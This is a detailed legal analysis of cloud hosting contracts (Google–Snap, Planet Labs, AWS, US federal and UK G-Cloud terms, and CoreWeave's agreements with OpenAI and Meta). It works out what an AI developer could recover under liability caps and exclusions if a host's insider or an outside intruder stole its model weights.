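Google's online terms have no exception for confidentiality, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Sections 13.1 and 13.2 are expressly subject to section 13.3, so its exceptions remove the exclusion of consequential damages as well as the liability cap. Silverpop's customer lost its case partly because a similar exception removed only the cap.

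The confidentiality exception matters most for model weights because the contract treats customer data as the customer's confidential information and defines it to include files, software, algorithms and "data models". By contrast, Microsoft's Customer Agreement appears to keep the limits in place when the leaked confidential information is customer data.

### Stolen weights under Snap's terms

If the developer in the test case had Snap's terms, it would rely on section 8 in version A, the insider's theft. Section 8 requires Google to "ensure" that employees who receive confidential information use it only for the purposes of the agreement. If Google gave the thief access for his work, Google broke this requirement, and the developer could claim its full $20.03 billion. The developer wouldn't have to show that the theft was Google's own infringement, which is the hardest step under the online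 terms.

Google's best argument would be that the thief never had permission to see the weights and got around Google's controls, as an outsider might. That would make version A resemble version B, the break-in.

Version B is harder because section 8 prohibits disclosing information, and a host that suffers a break-in hasn't obviously disclosed anything. The developer would rely on section 2.2, where Google promises measures to "ensure the security and confidentiality" of customer data. The exception covers breaches of "confidentiality obligations hereunder" without mentioning section 8, so the developer could argue that section 2.2 contains such an obligation. Google would reply that section 2.2 is about security, and that under the developer's reading the cap would limit little besides claims for downtime and lost data. The developer seems to have a slightly better argument, but $20 billion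 would depend on whether a judge read "confidentiality obligations" to include section 2.2.

If that argument failed, the developer could still try to prove gross negligence. California law governs the contract and generally defines gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful person would do. The contract's limits don't apply to gross negligence, so the developer wouldn't need a statute to set them aside.

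The table uses the earlier assumptions about proof and cleanup costs, plus the assumption that the redacted amount doesn't lower the cap below $10 billion.

| Event under Snap's terms | Most the developer recovers |
|---|---|
| Version A, by an employee with authorised access | $20.03 billion |
| Version B, if section 2.2 contains a confidentiality obligation or Google was grossly negligent | $20.03 billion |
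| Version B otherwise, if the weights' lost value is consequential | $30 million |
| Version B otherwise, if the weights' lost value is direct | $10 billion |
| Google carelessly deletes the only copy | About $2 billion |

The deletion would probably not breach confidentiality, so the cap and the exclusion would apply. But Snap's terms, unlike AWS's, don't exclude the value of the customer's content. The developer could claim the $2 billion training cost as a direct loss, and the cap would be high enough to cover it.

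Other parts of Snap's contract with Google would also help a developer. Google accepts responsibility for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own, which would matter if the thief worked for an outside maintenance company. Snap can recover losses that its affiliates suffer, so a developer with the same term could keep its models in a subsidiary without losing its claim. If Snap leaves because of a serious breach that Google doesn't cure, it owes no further minimum payments. The same term would let a developer stop paying a host that had let its weights leak, which the ordinary take-or-pay contract might not allow.

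The customer's right to inspect is weaker. Google's data processing terms, attached to the contract, let the customer read Google's security certificates and auditors' reports. Only a customer that has signed the EU's standard clauses for transferring personal data abroad can carry out its own audit. Those clauses don't cover weights, so a developer that would need evidence of how its weights were stolen should ask for a separate right to see access logs.

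Snap also accepted these exceptions for its own conduct. A developer with the same terms would face unlimited liability if its staff leaked Google's confidential information, such as unreleased chip designs. That risk isn't small, but accepting it seems reasonable for a developer that has far more to lose than its host does.

### A smaller customer: Planet Labs

Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth from satellites, signed with Google in December 2016, about six weeks before Snap. Google's *Order Form* for Planet caps each side's liability for direct damages at what Planet paid over a period before the event that gave rise to the liability, but the length of that period is blacked out. The contract excludes lost revenues and indirect losses, as Snap's does.

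Planet's list of unlimited liabilities is closer to Google's online terms. It includes fraud, indemnities, infringement of the other party's intellectual property rights, the customer's payment obligations and one redacted item. Planet could redact only what it treated as private, so that item was probably negotiated rather than taken from Google's published terms. It might be breach of confidentiality, which would protect Planet nearly as well as Snap in version A, because Planet's contract also treats customer data as confidential. It might equally be something much narrower.

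Google promised Planet less about security than it promised Snap. Planet's contract says the data centres must meet "reasonable security standards", followed by a redacted passage, whereas Google promised Snap that it would meet or exceed industry standards. Google also disclaims liability to Planet for deleting customer data and makes Planet solely responsible for securing and backing it up. The published text of Snap's disclaimer has no equivalent sentence.

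| Term | Google's online terms | Planet Labs, 2016 | Snap, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending | None in the main terms | About $34 million in fiscal 2027 | $400 million a year |
| Cap | 12 months' fees for the product family | Fees over a hidden period | 12 months' fees or a hidden amount, whichever is less |
| Uncapped breach of confidentiality | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Uncapped gross negligence | No | Unknown | Yes |
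| Uncapped infringement of the other party's intellectual property | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Planet Labs reported minimum spending commitments of $34.1 million for fiscal 2027 and $33.4 million for fiscal 2028. The company and Google were still amending their 2016 agreement in 2024, when they signed a fourth amendment to its pricing addendum. The 2016 agreement is therefore still the basis of their relationship, although an amendment could have changed the liability clause.

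Snap's clause may be out of date too. Law Insider lists later addenda, up to a tenth in 2019, most of them apparently about prices. Two refer to a "Google Cloud Master Agreement" as a possible alternative to the 2017 contract. Both published contracts also predate the time when a single file of model weights could be worth billions of dollars, and Google might be much less willing to accept uncapped liability for customer data today.

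### Why Google may have agreed

Snap's importance to Google probably counted for more than the contract's absolute size. Google didn't report its cloud business's size separately, but Fortune (2017) observed that $2 billion was a large sum for that business by any estimate. Google was competing with AWS, the market leader, and a well-known app that ran mostly on Google's servers was good advertising.

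Snap also had another provider when it negotiated with Google, because it had signed an enterprise agreement with AWS in March 2016. On 8 February 2017, nine days after signing the Google contract, it amended the AWS agreement and committed to spend $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Snap must spend $1 billion on AWS by 2021* gives annual minimums that rise from $50 million in 2017 to $350 million in 2021.

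The comparison with Planet fits this explanation, since Snap spent more and got better terms. But two contracts are too few to prove it, and they may differ for other reasons. Snap held the private messages of a great many people, so its lawyers had particular reason to insist on uncapped confidentiality. Planet's main asset was satellite images, many of which it sold to customers anyway.

### What companies have disclosed about AWS

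The evidence about AWS is mostly about money. CIO Dive reports that Pinterest agreed in 2017 to spend $750 million with AWS over six years and to keep "a substantial majority" of its monthly cloud usage there. According to its own filing, Pinterest did so "in return for negotiated concessions". These might include better liability terms, but a discount seems more likely, since Pinterest was negotiating to control its rising cloud bill. A customer that promises most of its business to one provider can no longer threaten to leave, so it has to get what it wants before it signs.

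In June 2026 Pinterest announced a planned $4 billion commitment to AWS through 2031, the company's largest infrastructure commitment to date. That is roughly $700 million a year, more than five times the average under the 2017 deal. The law firm Sidley (2026) represented AWS. AWS is unlikely to have hired outside lawyers just to accept its own standard form, so the two sides presumably negotiated the text. Neither Pinterest's announcement nor Sidley's describes the liability terms, and Law Insider's collection of Pinterest's published contracts includes loan and employment agreements but none with AWS.

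At least one listed company has published its liability terms with AWS, but they were the standard terms of the AWS Customer Agreement, which it included as an exhibit to its securities filings in 2017. Another company filed a later version in 2019.

The company in the 2017 filing stored its whole business on AWS and depended on it enough to publish the contract, but it still had AWS's ordinary terms. Those terms let AWS end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. They also required the customer to indemnify AWS against third-party claims, with no indemnity from AWS in return.

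The filing doesn't show that AWS refused to negotiate, because the company may never have asked. A small company whose website runs on AWS can depend on it completely while spending very little. The filing also doesn't rule out a separate deal on price, because the agreement leaves earlier commitments to buy services in place. Snap's enterprise agreement with AWS is better evidence that AWS uses a different form of contract for large customers.

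### Surveys of cloud negotiations

The filed contracts came from companies that were listing their shares or already had. To reach a wider group, Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden of Queen Mary University of London interviewed more than 20 organisations, including providers, customers and law firms, for *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012). They found that liability was the most negotiated term, followed by service levels, security and privacy, the customer's ability to leave, the provider's right to change the service, and intellectual property. The interviews date from when the cloud market was young, and people who agree to talk about their negotiations may not be typical.

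In 2020, the university's researchers published a review of the standard contracts for 40 cloud services. It covers the terms that providers offer to everyone, so it shows only where negotiations start. World Commerce & Contracting, an association of contract managers, regularly asks its members which terms they negotiate most, and limitation of liability has come first in most of its rankings. A term can rank first because customers always ask about it and providers always refuse, so the ranking is weak evidence of who wins.

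The EU Data Act requires the European Commission to recommend non-binding model clauses for cloud contracts, and the set that its expert group drafted covers liability. These clauses may help customers in Europe, since a lab could propose them as a text that neither side's lawyers wrote. But a provider can refuse to use them, whereas the Data Act's rule against unfair imposed terms binds the provider wherever that rule applies. The model clauses are therefore likely to help most when the customer already has some bargaining power.

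### What a super-cap pays for

Snap negotiated a contract in which the liability cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality. A provider that won't go that far may offer a higher cap, called a super-cap, for security failures. Parties usually set it as a multiple of annual fees, a fixed sum, or the greater of the two. The fixed sum matters to small customers because a startup that pays its host $200,000 a year could recover only $600,000 under a super-cap of three times its fees, and a serious investigation could use up all of that. The multiple matters far more to a developer that pays $10 billion a year.

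Many super-caps come with a list of the costs that the provider will pay. Lawyers developed these lists for leaks of personal data, and few of the usual items fit stolen weights:

- **Notification.** Data protection laws often require a company to tell the people whose data has leaked. Weights aren't personal data, so there may be nobody the law requires the developer to tell. The developer might want to warn its customers or the government, but a clause that covers only legally required notices wouldn't pay for that.
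- **Credit monitoring.** This service alerts people if a thief opens accounts in their names. It is useless after a theft of weights alone.
- **Fines.** The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and the Commission can fine those that don't. A host's careless security could therefore contribute to a fine on the developer. But a clause that covers only fines under data protection law would exclude it, and some legal systems don't let a company pass its fines on to someone else.
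- **Investigation and repair.** These costs arise after any theft, and they make up the $30 million in the test case.

A developer would do better to write its own list, which could include the costs of finding and removing copies of the weights, getting court orders against people who use them, and monitoring for misuse of the stolen model. None of these costs would come close to $20 billion, so the developer also needs some payment for the lost value of the weights.

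One option is to agree on the damages in advance. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to calculate, but not if it is a penalty. Training cost is an obvious basis because the developer's accounts record it, whereas experts could argue for years over a forecast of lost profits. But training cost would probably understate the loss of a successful model and overstate the loss of one that the developer was about to replace, so the sum might have to fall as the model ages.

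If the parties in the test case agreed on a super-cap of $30 billion, three times the annual fees, what the developer recovered would depend on the list:

| Losses that the super-cap covers | Most the developer recovers |
|---|---|
| Required notices, credit monitoring and data protection fines | Little or nothing |
| Those costs, plus investigation and repair | $30 million |
| Those costs, plus an agreed sum equal to the training cost | $2.03 billion |
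| Every kind of loss, including lost profits | $20.03 billion |

A host might well prefer the third row to the fourth, because it would know its maximum exposure when it signed and could price that risk or try to insure it. An exposure of $2 billion, a fifth of what the developer pays it each year, would also give the host a real financial reason to prevent a leak.

The wording of the clause that triggers the super-cap matters as much as the list. Snap's contract defines a "Data Incident" as unlawful access to any customer data on Google's systems, which would include weights, and requires Google to notify the customer promptly and take reasonable steps to limit the harm. The same document has a separate, narrower term for personal data. If a super-cap applied only to breaches of personal data, a theft of the weights alone would not trigger it, and the ordinary cap would apply.

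## What governments have negotiated

Unlike most companies, governments publish the terms on which they buy cloud services. They also tend to write the contract themselves and require the provider to accept it. The United States government's standard clause for commercial purchases has no liability cap, but an agency can easily give up that advantage. The British government accepts caps but doesn't let a provider's own terms change them. Both governments wrote these terms for public bodies, so some would be useful to a developer of AI models and others nearly worthless.

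### The American clause

A US agency that buys a commercial service ordinarily uses clause 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under paragraph (p), the provider isn't liable for "consequential damages resulting from any defect or deficiencies in accepted items" unless an express warranty provides otherwise.

The government has recently rewritten much of the regulation but kept this sentence. The revised clause, dated November 2025, appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026), and its paragraph (p) is identical to the one in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023). The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* has required the Pentagon's contracting officers to use the revised rules since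 1 February 2026. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, changes several paragraphs of the older clause in its *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services (FAR DEVIATION)* (2023), but not paragraph (p). The clause may soon have a new number, because the council that writes the regulation is considering renumbering all the clauses, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

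With no cap, a customer can recover its direct losses in full. The exclusion is also narrower than the one in the AWS agreement. It covers lost profits only if they are consequential, it doesn't mention the value of the customer's content, and it applies only to defects in what the customer has accepted.

If the developer in the test case had this clause, the host in version B would argue, probably correctly, that its careless security was a deficiency in the service. The developer would recover its $30 million of cleanup costs. It could also claim the weights' lost value if it persuaded a judge that this was a direct loss. *Silverpop* weighs against that argument, but without a cap, winning it could bring the developer about $20 billion.

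In version A, the developer could argue that an employee's theft isn't a defect in the service, because the servers and storage worked as promised. If that argument succeeded, the exclusion would not apply, and under the ordinary rule in *Hadley v. Baxendale*, a host that knew what it was holding could owe the full $20.03 billion. The host would reply that a service whose staff can steal a customer's files is deficient.

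The word "accepted" might also help the developer. The clause lets the government inspect services before accepting them, so a customer could claim that it never accepted the service for the month of the theft. But it's hard to say when a customer accepts a service that runs continuously, and a judge might find the argument contrived.

A developer that copied the clause would have to add a promise to protect its data, because the clause contains none. The provider only warrants that what it delivers is merchantable and fit for the purpose described in the contract. The opening words of paragraph (p) suggest that one express warranty could both create the duty and lift the exclusion, if the provider warranted that it would keep the weights secret and pay consequential damages if it failed.

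### How an agency can lose the advantage

Paragraph (r) of the revised clause ranks the parts of the contract in case they conflict, with addenda fourth and the liability paragraph sixth. If an agency attaches the provider's standard agreement as an addendum, the provider's cap and exclusions will therefore probably apply. The older text listed software licences among the addenda. The revised text does not, but the surrounding rules still direct agencies to buy commercial software on the licences that vendors customarily offer the public, provided these comply with federal law and meet the government's needs.

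The government protects itself much more firmly against indemnities. The paragraph on unauthorised obligations ranks second in the order of precedence, above any addendum. In the older text, it strikes out any supplier's term requiring an indemnity that would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, a law that stops agencies from committing money Congress hasn't provided. The customer's indemnity in the AWS agreement would probably fall under this rule. A private developer can't rely on the Act, so it would have to negotiate the same protection.

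The American clause is weak evidence of what a hyperscaler will concede, because it is the government's own default and an agency that wants a particular service may agree to drop it in an addendum. The clause still gives a developer's lawyers a published contract form without a cap that the world's largest buyer uses every day.

Other paragraphs of the clause would also help a developer. The provider can't change the terms without a written agreement, whereas AWS can post a new version on its website. The clause excuses a provider for events beyond its control only if they happened "without its fault or negligence". A careless provider therefore couldn't rely on the foreign-state defence that AWS might raise under its own agreement.

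The government can also end the contract whenever it likes, paying for the share of the work already done plus reasonable charges from ending it early. This is nearly the opposite of a take-or-pay commitment. A host that has borrowed money to build data centres for one customer could hardly agree to such a termination right.

### Britain's G-Cloud contract

British public bodies can buy cloud services from a shared catalogue, G-Cloud. The latest version, G-Cloud 15, opened on 6 August 2026 and has more than 4,000 suppliers, according to the Government Commercial Agency's *G-Cloud 15*. Suppliers accept one set of terms to join, and each purchase is a separate "call-off contract" on those terms. The agency was called the Crown Commercial Service until April 2026, and the contract documents still use that name.

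Clause 14 of the Crown Commercial Service's *CCS General Terms* (2025, version 1.1) by default caps each side's liability at £5 million or 150% of the estimated yearly charges, whichever is greater. For G-Cloud, the Crown Commercial Service's *Framework Award Form* (2025) lowers the cap to the greater of £500,000 or 125% of those charges, possibly to keep small suppliers in the catalogue. Hosting for information classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest British security classification, has a higher cap of £20 million or 125%, whichever is greater. The Government Commercial Agency now lists a version 1.2 of the General Terms.

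Under these terms, the cap for the developer in the test case would be $12.5 billion. But clause 14.3 excludes lost profits, turnover, savings and business opportunities, "whether direct or indirect", so the developer would again recover its $30 million of cleanup costs and none of the $20 billion.

This cap still avoids several weaknesses of the AWS one. It counts the charges for the whole contract, so nobody has to work out which service leaked. In the first year the cap depends on an estimate the buyer enters in the order form, so a new customer has a full year's cap from the first day. The cap resets each contract year, so a leak in one year doesn't use up the next year's cap.

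### The separate limit for data

A supplier that breaches the data security clause, or data protection law, must indemnify the buyer against "any and all Losses" (clause 17.6.4). Clause 14.7 limits this indemnity to a separate sum for each contract year and keeps the exclusion of lost profits. Outside the classified lot, that sum is £10 million, however large the contract:

| Estimated charges per year | General cap | Limit on the data indemnity |
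|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | £500,000 | £10 million |
| £1 million | £1.25 million | £10 million |
| £8 million | £10 million | £10 million |
| £1 billion | £1.25 billion | £10 million |

For a small public body, the data limit is a valuable super-cap, up to 20 times the general cap. For contracts above £8 million a year, it is lower than the general cap. In the test case it comes to roughly $13 million, less than half of the developer's cleanup costs.

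A large customer would therefore avoid the indemnity and sue for an ordinary breach. It could rely on the award form, which forbids suppliers to copy or disclose the buyer's content except as needed to provide the service, or on clause 18, which requires each side to keep the other's confidential information secure. The supplier would object that a specific limit for data is pointless if the buyer can avoid it by citing a different clause. But clause 14.7 limits only liability "under Clause 17.6.4". The separate limit also adds protection for most buyers, and it would be odd if it reduced protection for the largest ones.

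The indemnity also seems to cover more than citizens' personal data. Clause 17 protects "Government Data", and another clause refers to Government Data "that is Personal Data", which implies that some is not. A developer copying the clause would replace "Government Data" with a term whose definition expressly includes its model weights.

Earlier G-Cloud contracts handled data differently. A contract for administration software with Restoration and Renewal (2025), the programme restoring the Palace of Westminster, limited the supplier's annual liability to 150% of the first year's charges for data failures and 125% for other failures. The supplier wasn't a hyperscaler. On the developer's figures, 150% would be $15 billion, so a percentage cap would protect a large customer far better than a fixed cap of £10 million.

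An older order form on Contracts Finder, a government website that publishes public contracts, set the data limit at the greater of £1 million or 125% of the charges payable over the whole term. On a five-year contract at $10 billion a year, that formula would produce a limit of $62.5 billion, more than the entire loss in the test case. But the limit applied to "direct loss, destruction, corruption, degradation of or damage to" the buyer's data. Someone who copies a file without altering it arguably does none of these things, so a theft of weights might have fallen under the limit for other failures. A developer could avoid this doubt with a clause that names copying and disclosure.

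### When the thief works for the supplier

The British terms deal with version A better than most commercial terms do. Under clause 9.3.1, the supplier indemnifies the buyer against wilful misconduct by the supplier, its subcontractors and its staff. A developer with this clause wouldn't have to prove that the employee's theft was the host's own act, which is often the decisive question under American terms. However, clause 14.5, which lists the uncapped indemnities, includes those for claims by the supplier's staff, unpaid tax and intellectual property claims, but not the one for wilful misconduct. That indemnity therefore stays under the general cap, and lost profits remain excluded.

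Clause 14.4 may help the developer more, because it removes the limits on a party's liability for "bribery or fraud or fraudulent misrepresentation by it or its employees". If a foreign government paid the employee to copy the weights, the developer could call that bribery, since British law criminalises taking bribes as well as paying them. If he acted alone, the developer could call it fraud, since British criminal law treats the dishonest abuse of a position of trust as a kind of fraud. The host would answer that "fraud" in a commercial contract normally means deceiving the other party, and that the employee deceived nobody at the developer.

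Even if the developer won that argument, it might not recover its lost profits. Clause 14.4 applies "in spite of" clauses 14.1 and 14.2, which contain the caps, but doesn't mention clause 14.3, which excludes lost profits. Read literally, it would lift only the caps, as the carve-out in *Silverpop* did. But the British clause provides that neither party "limits or excludes" the listed liabilities, and the word "excludes" would have little effect if it didn't reach clause 14.3. The developer has the better reading, though clause 14.4 would be clearer if it also named clause 14.3.

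The table puts the two governments' terms side by side, on the same assumptions about proof and cleanup costs as before.

| Terms and finding | Most the developer recovers |
|---|---|
| American clause, lost profits and lost value both consequential | $30 million |
| American clause, theft not a defect in accepted items | $20.03 billion |
| British terms, data indemnity only | About $13 million |
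| British terms, ordinary breach | $30 million |
| British terms, weights' lost value a direct loss that clause 14.3 doesn't exclude | $12.5 billion |
| British terms, bribery or fraud by an employee, exclusion lifted as well | $20.03 billion |

### Whether the supplier's own terms count

A supplier's standard terms can't change these results under G-Cloud 15. Suppliers may attach certain documents of their own, such as a licence or an acceptable use policy, but the Crown Commercial Service's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)* (2025) makes them ineffective to the extent that they contain indemnities or materially affect either side's liability. Terms that the buyer's staff click to accept on the supplier's website have no effect either.

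If AWS attached its Customer Agreement, the exclusion for "the value of your content" and the cap based on particular services would therefore have no effect. The supplier's documents rank above the General Terms in the order of precedence, so the buyer depends on this rule and not on the ranking. Suppliers also can't change their service terms later in a way that materially affects liability. If a buyer reasonably objects to a change and the two sides don't settle the objection within ten days, the buyer can leave without paying for its remaining minimum commitment.

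Earlier versions of G-Cloud relied only on an order of precedence among the contract documents. In one order form on Contracts Finder, the call-off contract prevailed over the supplier's terms wherever they conflicted. This left suppliers more room to add limits on subjects the call-off contract didn't cover.

A supplier can still influence the order form, which ranks first among the contract documents. For G-Cloud 14, Amazon Web Services gave buyers a call-off form already filled in with its own entries. The G-Cloud 15 form lets the parties choose a different liability cap, and the Crown Commercial Service advises buyers to do so only after assessing the risk and getting approval. A busy council that accepts a supplier's draft could therefore agree to a lower cap. A developer could use the same freedom to ask for a higher one.

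### What buying power achieved

The notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website, gives an estimated total value for G-Cloud 15 of £14 billion before tax. Spread evenly over four years, that is about £3.5 billion a year, shared among thousands of suppliers. The developer in the test case pays its one host more than twice that each year. The government therefore got its terms by controlling entry to a market, rather than by being a giant customer of any single provider. A provider that wants to sell through the catalogue has to accept the liability clause before it deals with any buyer.

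A developer could imitate this by sending the same contract to several hosts and excluding any bidder that rejects the liability clause. This works only if the developer has several hosts to choose from, and hosts with enough advanced chips are much scarcer than companies that sell software to local councils.

The two governments also gave up little when they accepted exclusions for lost profits. Most public bodies don't earn profits, so a leak costs them money for investigators, notices, compensation and repairs, which they can often claim as direct losses. A host may cite government contracts as proof that excluding lost profits is normal even for powerful customers, but the developer can reply that those customers generally had no profits to lose.

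A smaller British term worth copying requires the supplier to repay any fine or penalty that its breach causes the buyer, along with the costs of defending the case. The term covers more than data protection fines, so similar wording could cover a fine under the EU's AI Act where the law allows it. The indemnity falls under the general cap.

If the supplier commits a material default, the buyer can end the contract immediately and stop paying. The supplier then owes the reasonable cost of buying a replacement for the rest of the contract period. For a developer with years left on a take-or-pay commitment, these rights could be worth billions of dollars, especially if the price of AI chips had risen since it signed. The host would argue, probably correctly, that the general cap limits how much of the replacement cost it owes.

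When a supplier's fault destroys or corrupts data, the buyer can have the data restored at the supplier's expense. If the only copy of a model's weights were lost, the developer might argue that restoring them meant retraining the model, at a cost of $2 billion. The supplier would answer that retraining produces a new model and doesn't restore the old one. A developer could settle this in advance by defining restoration in the contract to include retraining.

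The British terms also help buyers get evidence of a breach. Suppliers must report a breach that exposes the buyer's content within 48 hours of learning of it. Buyers of hosting can't inspect the supplier's physical infrastructure, but the agency can after a known or reasonably suspected breach, and it may share the report with the buyer in confidence. Hosts often refuse inspections because a customer might see other customers' systems. Having a neutral inspector report to the developer would address much of that concern.

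The classified lot is the closest precedent for weights. Its liability limit for data is the greater of £20 million or 125% of yearly charges, and *G-Cloud 15 (G15) framework*, a briefing by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that its insurance requirements are also significantly higher. When classified files or weights are stolen, the owner's main loss is secrecy. The government evidently thought this risk justified a larger limit than the one for ordinary public data, and a developer can make the same case to a host. The developer would still have to negotiate the removal of the exclusion of lost profits, which also applies to the classified lot.

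## CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta

CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, has published its master contracts with OpenAI and Meta, which both train frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the OpenAI *Master Services Agreement* on 7 May 2025, and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, signed it the next day. The Meta *Master Services Agreement* has signatures dated 8 and 10 December 2023. New York law governs both. CoreWeave redacted the amounts of the liability caps, but the surrounding wording shows which losses each developer could claim after a leak.

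Neither contract contains a price, because separate order forms set the amounts. CoreWeave valued its OpenAI deals at up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, about $22.4 billion in total. The March deal had its own master agreement, according to a loan document posted by Boardroom Alpha, so OpenAI's terms for its largest order may differ from those discussed here. CoreWeave (2025) reported a deal with Meta of up to about $14.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025. In April 2026, Meta raised its commitments to $35 billion through 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*.

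An order form prevails over the master contract in both cases, so a particular order could also carry different liability terms.

### What OpenAI's contract leaves uncapped

The OpenAI contract covers weights as "Processed Customer Data", which includes any files that the customer uploads, creates or stores on the machines it rents. Section 8(a) sets one cap for ordinary breaches and another for breaches of the security standards that CoreWeave must meet. The redactions hide both numbers, but companies usually make the security cap the higher one, so it is probably a super-cap. The section begins with the exceptions:

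- wilful misconduct or gross negligence by either party or any subcontractor
- either party's breach of its confidentiality obligations
- each side's indemnity against infringement claims
- the customer's indemnity for unlawful use of the service

Section 8(b) excludes lost revenue and all indirect, incidental and consequential damages, with the same four exceptions and a few more. So, as in Snap's contract with Google, neither the cap nor the exclusion applies to a breach of confidentiality.

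For a breach of the security standards, Section 8(b) lifts the exclusion only for CoreWeave's duty to indemnify the customer against third-party claims. If the developer's own customers sued it over the leak, CoreWeave would have to cover the cost, up to the security cap. The developer's lost revenue would remain excluded. In the test case, the developer could claim $20.03 billion if the leak was a breach of confidentiality, but perhaps only its $30 million of cleanup costs if it was just a breach of the security standards.

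### An insider takes the weights

OpenAI rents "bare metal" under this contract, meaning whole physical machines that it runs itself. CoreWeave's technicians still do the hands-on work in the data centre, such as repairing failed parts. The thief in version A of the test case might be a technician who removes a disk for repair and copies it.

Section 4(a) bars CoreWeave from accessing, using or disclosing customer data except to comply with the law. Section 3(c) prohibits it from letting its personnel copy or distribute that data to third parties. Section 6(b) requires it to protect confidential information from everyone except staff and contractors who need access for their work, and a technician who replaces disks doesn't need to read them.

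CoreWeave would reply that the thief acted for himself, and the contract's wording partly supports this. The exception in section 8 covers a breach by "either party" of its confidentiality obligations. The indemnity in section 9 is wider, because it covers confidentiality breaches by CoreWeave "or its Representatives", a term that includes employees. The exception for wilful misconduct names subcontractors but not employees. CoreWeave could argue that the parties covered employees in the indemnity and deliberately left them out of the exceptions.

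That argument doesn't defeat a claim under section 6(b), which requires CoreWeave itself to keep unauthorised people, including its own staff, away from the data. If one technician could take an unencrypted disk home without anyone checking, CoreWeave broke that promise whatever the thief's motive. Section 4(e) also keeps CoreWeave responsible for customer data lost through its personnel. The developer would probably recover its full $20.03 billion without having to meet New York's demanding test for gross negligence. The developer's claim would be weaker if the thief had got around careful precautions, because section 6(b) requires a standard of care and doesn't guarantee the result.

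A leak could also happen when the contract ends. If CoreWeave terminates over a breach by OpenAI, section 10(d) lets it sell the servers or set them up for another customer, but only after removing OpenAI's confidential information. If a disk reached the next customer with the weights still on it, CoreWeave itself would have handed them over, which would be a clearer breach of confidentiality than either version of the test case.

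### An outsider breaks in

In version B, the developer's first obstacle to recovery is section 4(b), which makes the customer "solely responsible for securing" its data, except to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of the security standards caused the incident. This clause overrides any contrary term in the contract. If an outsider got in even though CoreWeave had met the standards, the developer would probably recover nothing.

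CoreWeave must protect customer data at least as rigorously as its own, meet the industry standards for similar cloud vendors, and follow an exhibit whose text it left out of the filing. The host in version B was careless, so the developer would probably prove a breach, unless the intruder came in through the developer's own account.

The developer would then have to show that the break-in was also a breach of confidentiality. CoreWeave would argue that the parties agreed to a separate cap for security failures because they expected it to cover break-ins. Most serious break-ins expose confidential information, so if they were treated as breaches of confidentiality instead, the security cap would rarely apply to them.

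A developer with OpenAI's terms would rely on section 6(b), which requires CoreWeave to protect confidential information from "disclosure to or access by any third party". A hacker who reads the weights is a third party who has gained access. The word "access" matters because a clause that prohibits disclosure, like Snap's, may not cover a break-in.

Section 6(b) requires CoreWeave to protect a customer's information with at least as much care as "its own most important confidential information", so a break-in isn't always a breach. Suppose CoreWeave keeps its loan documents behind hardware keys and two-person approval, but lets technicians manage customers' machines with a shared password. An intruder who used that password to take the weights would have exploited a breach of section 6. If the intruder instead used an unknown flaw in software that CoreWeave also relied on to protect its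 own secrets, CoreWeave could argue that it had treated the customer's information as carefully as its own.

A host that is careless with everything might meet this standard. The developer would answer that the promise to "hold Confidential Information in confidence" is a separate duty, and that the comparison only adds to it. That answer is plausible but uncertain. The developer would also need evidence of how CoreWeave protects its own secrets, which it could probably get only through a lawsuit.

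Even if CoreWeave breached section 6, it could also argue that the security cap, which follows the words "provided that with respect to", is a special rule for every breach of the security standards, including those that also breach confidentiality. The developer's reading, that the exceptions apply to both caps, fits the grammar better because the exceptions come at the start of the sentence. It also leaves the security cap with a purpose, since that cap would still cover deleted or corrupted files, and break-ins where CoreWeave fell below industry standards but treated the customer's secrets as well as its own.

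CoreWeave's earlier contract with Meta also helps the developer. It expressly provides that a security breach isn't a breach of confidentiality, and the OpenAI contract, signed 17 months later, has no such sentence. The comparison shows that CoreWeave knew how to exclude security breaches from its confidentiality obligations. But the Meta contract is weak evidence of what CoreWeave agreed with OpenAI, and a New York court would ordinarily consider it only if the court found the OpenAI contract's wording ambiguous.

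The table uses the earlier assumptions about proof and cleanup costs, and assumes that both caps exceed $30 million.

| Event under OpenAI's terms | Most the developer recovers |
|---|---|
| Insider theft that breaches section 6 | $20.03 billion |
| Break-in, and CoreWeave guarded the weights less carefully than its own secrets or was grossly negligent | $20.03 billion |
| Break-in that breaches only the security standards, if the weights' lost value is consequential | $30 million |
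| Break-in that breaches only the security standards, if the weights' lost value is direct | $20.03 billion or the security cap, whichever is less |
| Break-in although CoreWeave met the security standards | Nothing |

A developer negotiating a similar contract could settle the main question by reversing the sentence in Meta's contract, so that any unauthorised access to the developer's weights caused by a breach of the security standards is also a breach of confidentiality. CoreWeave would probably resist, since the security cap would then have little effect.

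OpenAI's contract also helps with evidence. After a security incident, section 4(h) requires CoreWeave to preserve its records and cooperate fully with the customer's investigation. Section 4(b) contemplates that the customer will test CoreWeave's defences and requires the customer to give CoreWeave the results. If a test found a serious flaw and CoreWeave left it open for months, the customer could use that to prove gross negligence, much as the burgled bank in *Abacus* relied on its security companies' knowledge of faulty equipment. CoreWeave would respond that the customer also knew about the flaw and still left its weights on the vulnerable machines.

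### The losses that count as direct

The last sentence of section 8(b) lists losses that the parties agree to treat as direct damages, despite anything to the contrary in the contract:

- damages from unauthorised disclosure of customer data, to the extent that CoreWeave's breach of section 6 caused them
- fines or settlements owed to a state or federal agency
- the cost of notifying individuals or government agencies
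- credit monitoring or identity theft insurance for up to a year
- other mitigation that the law requires

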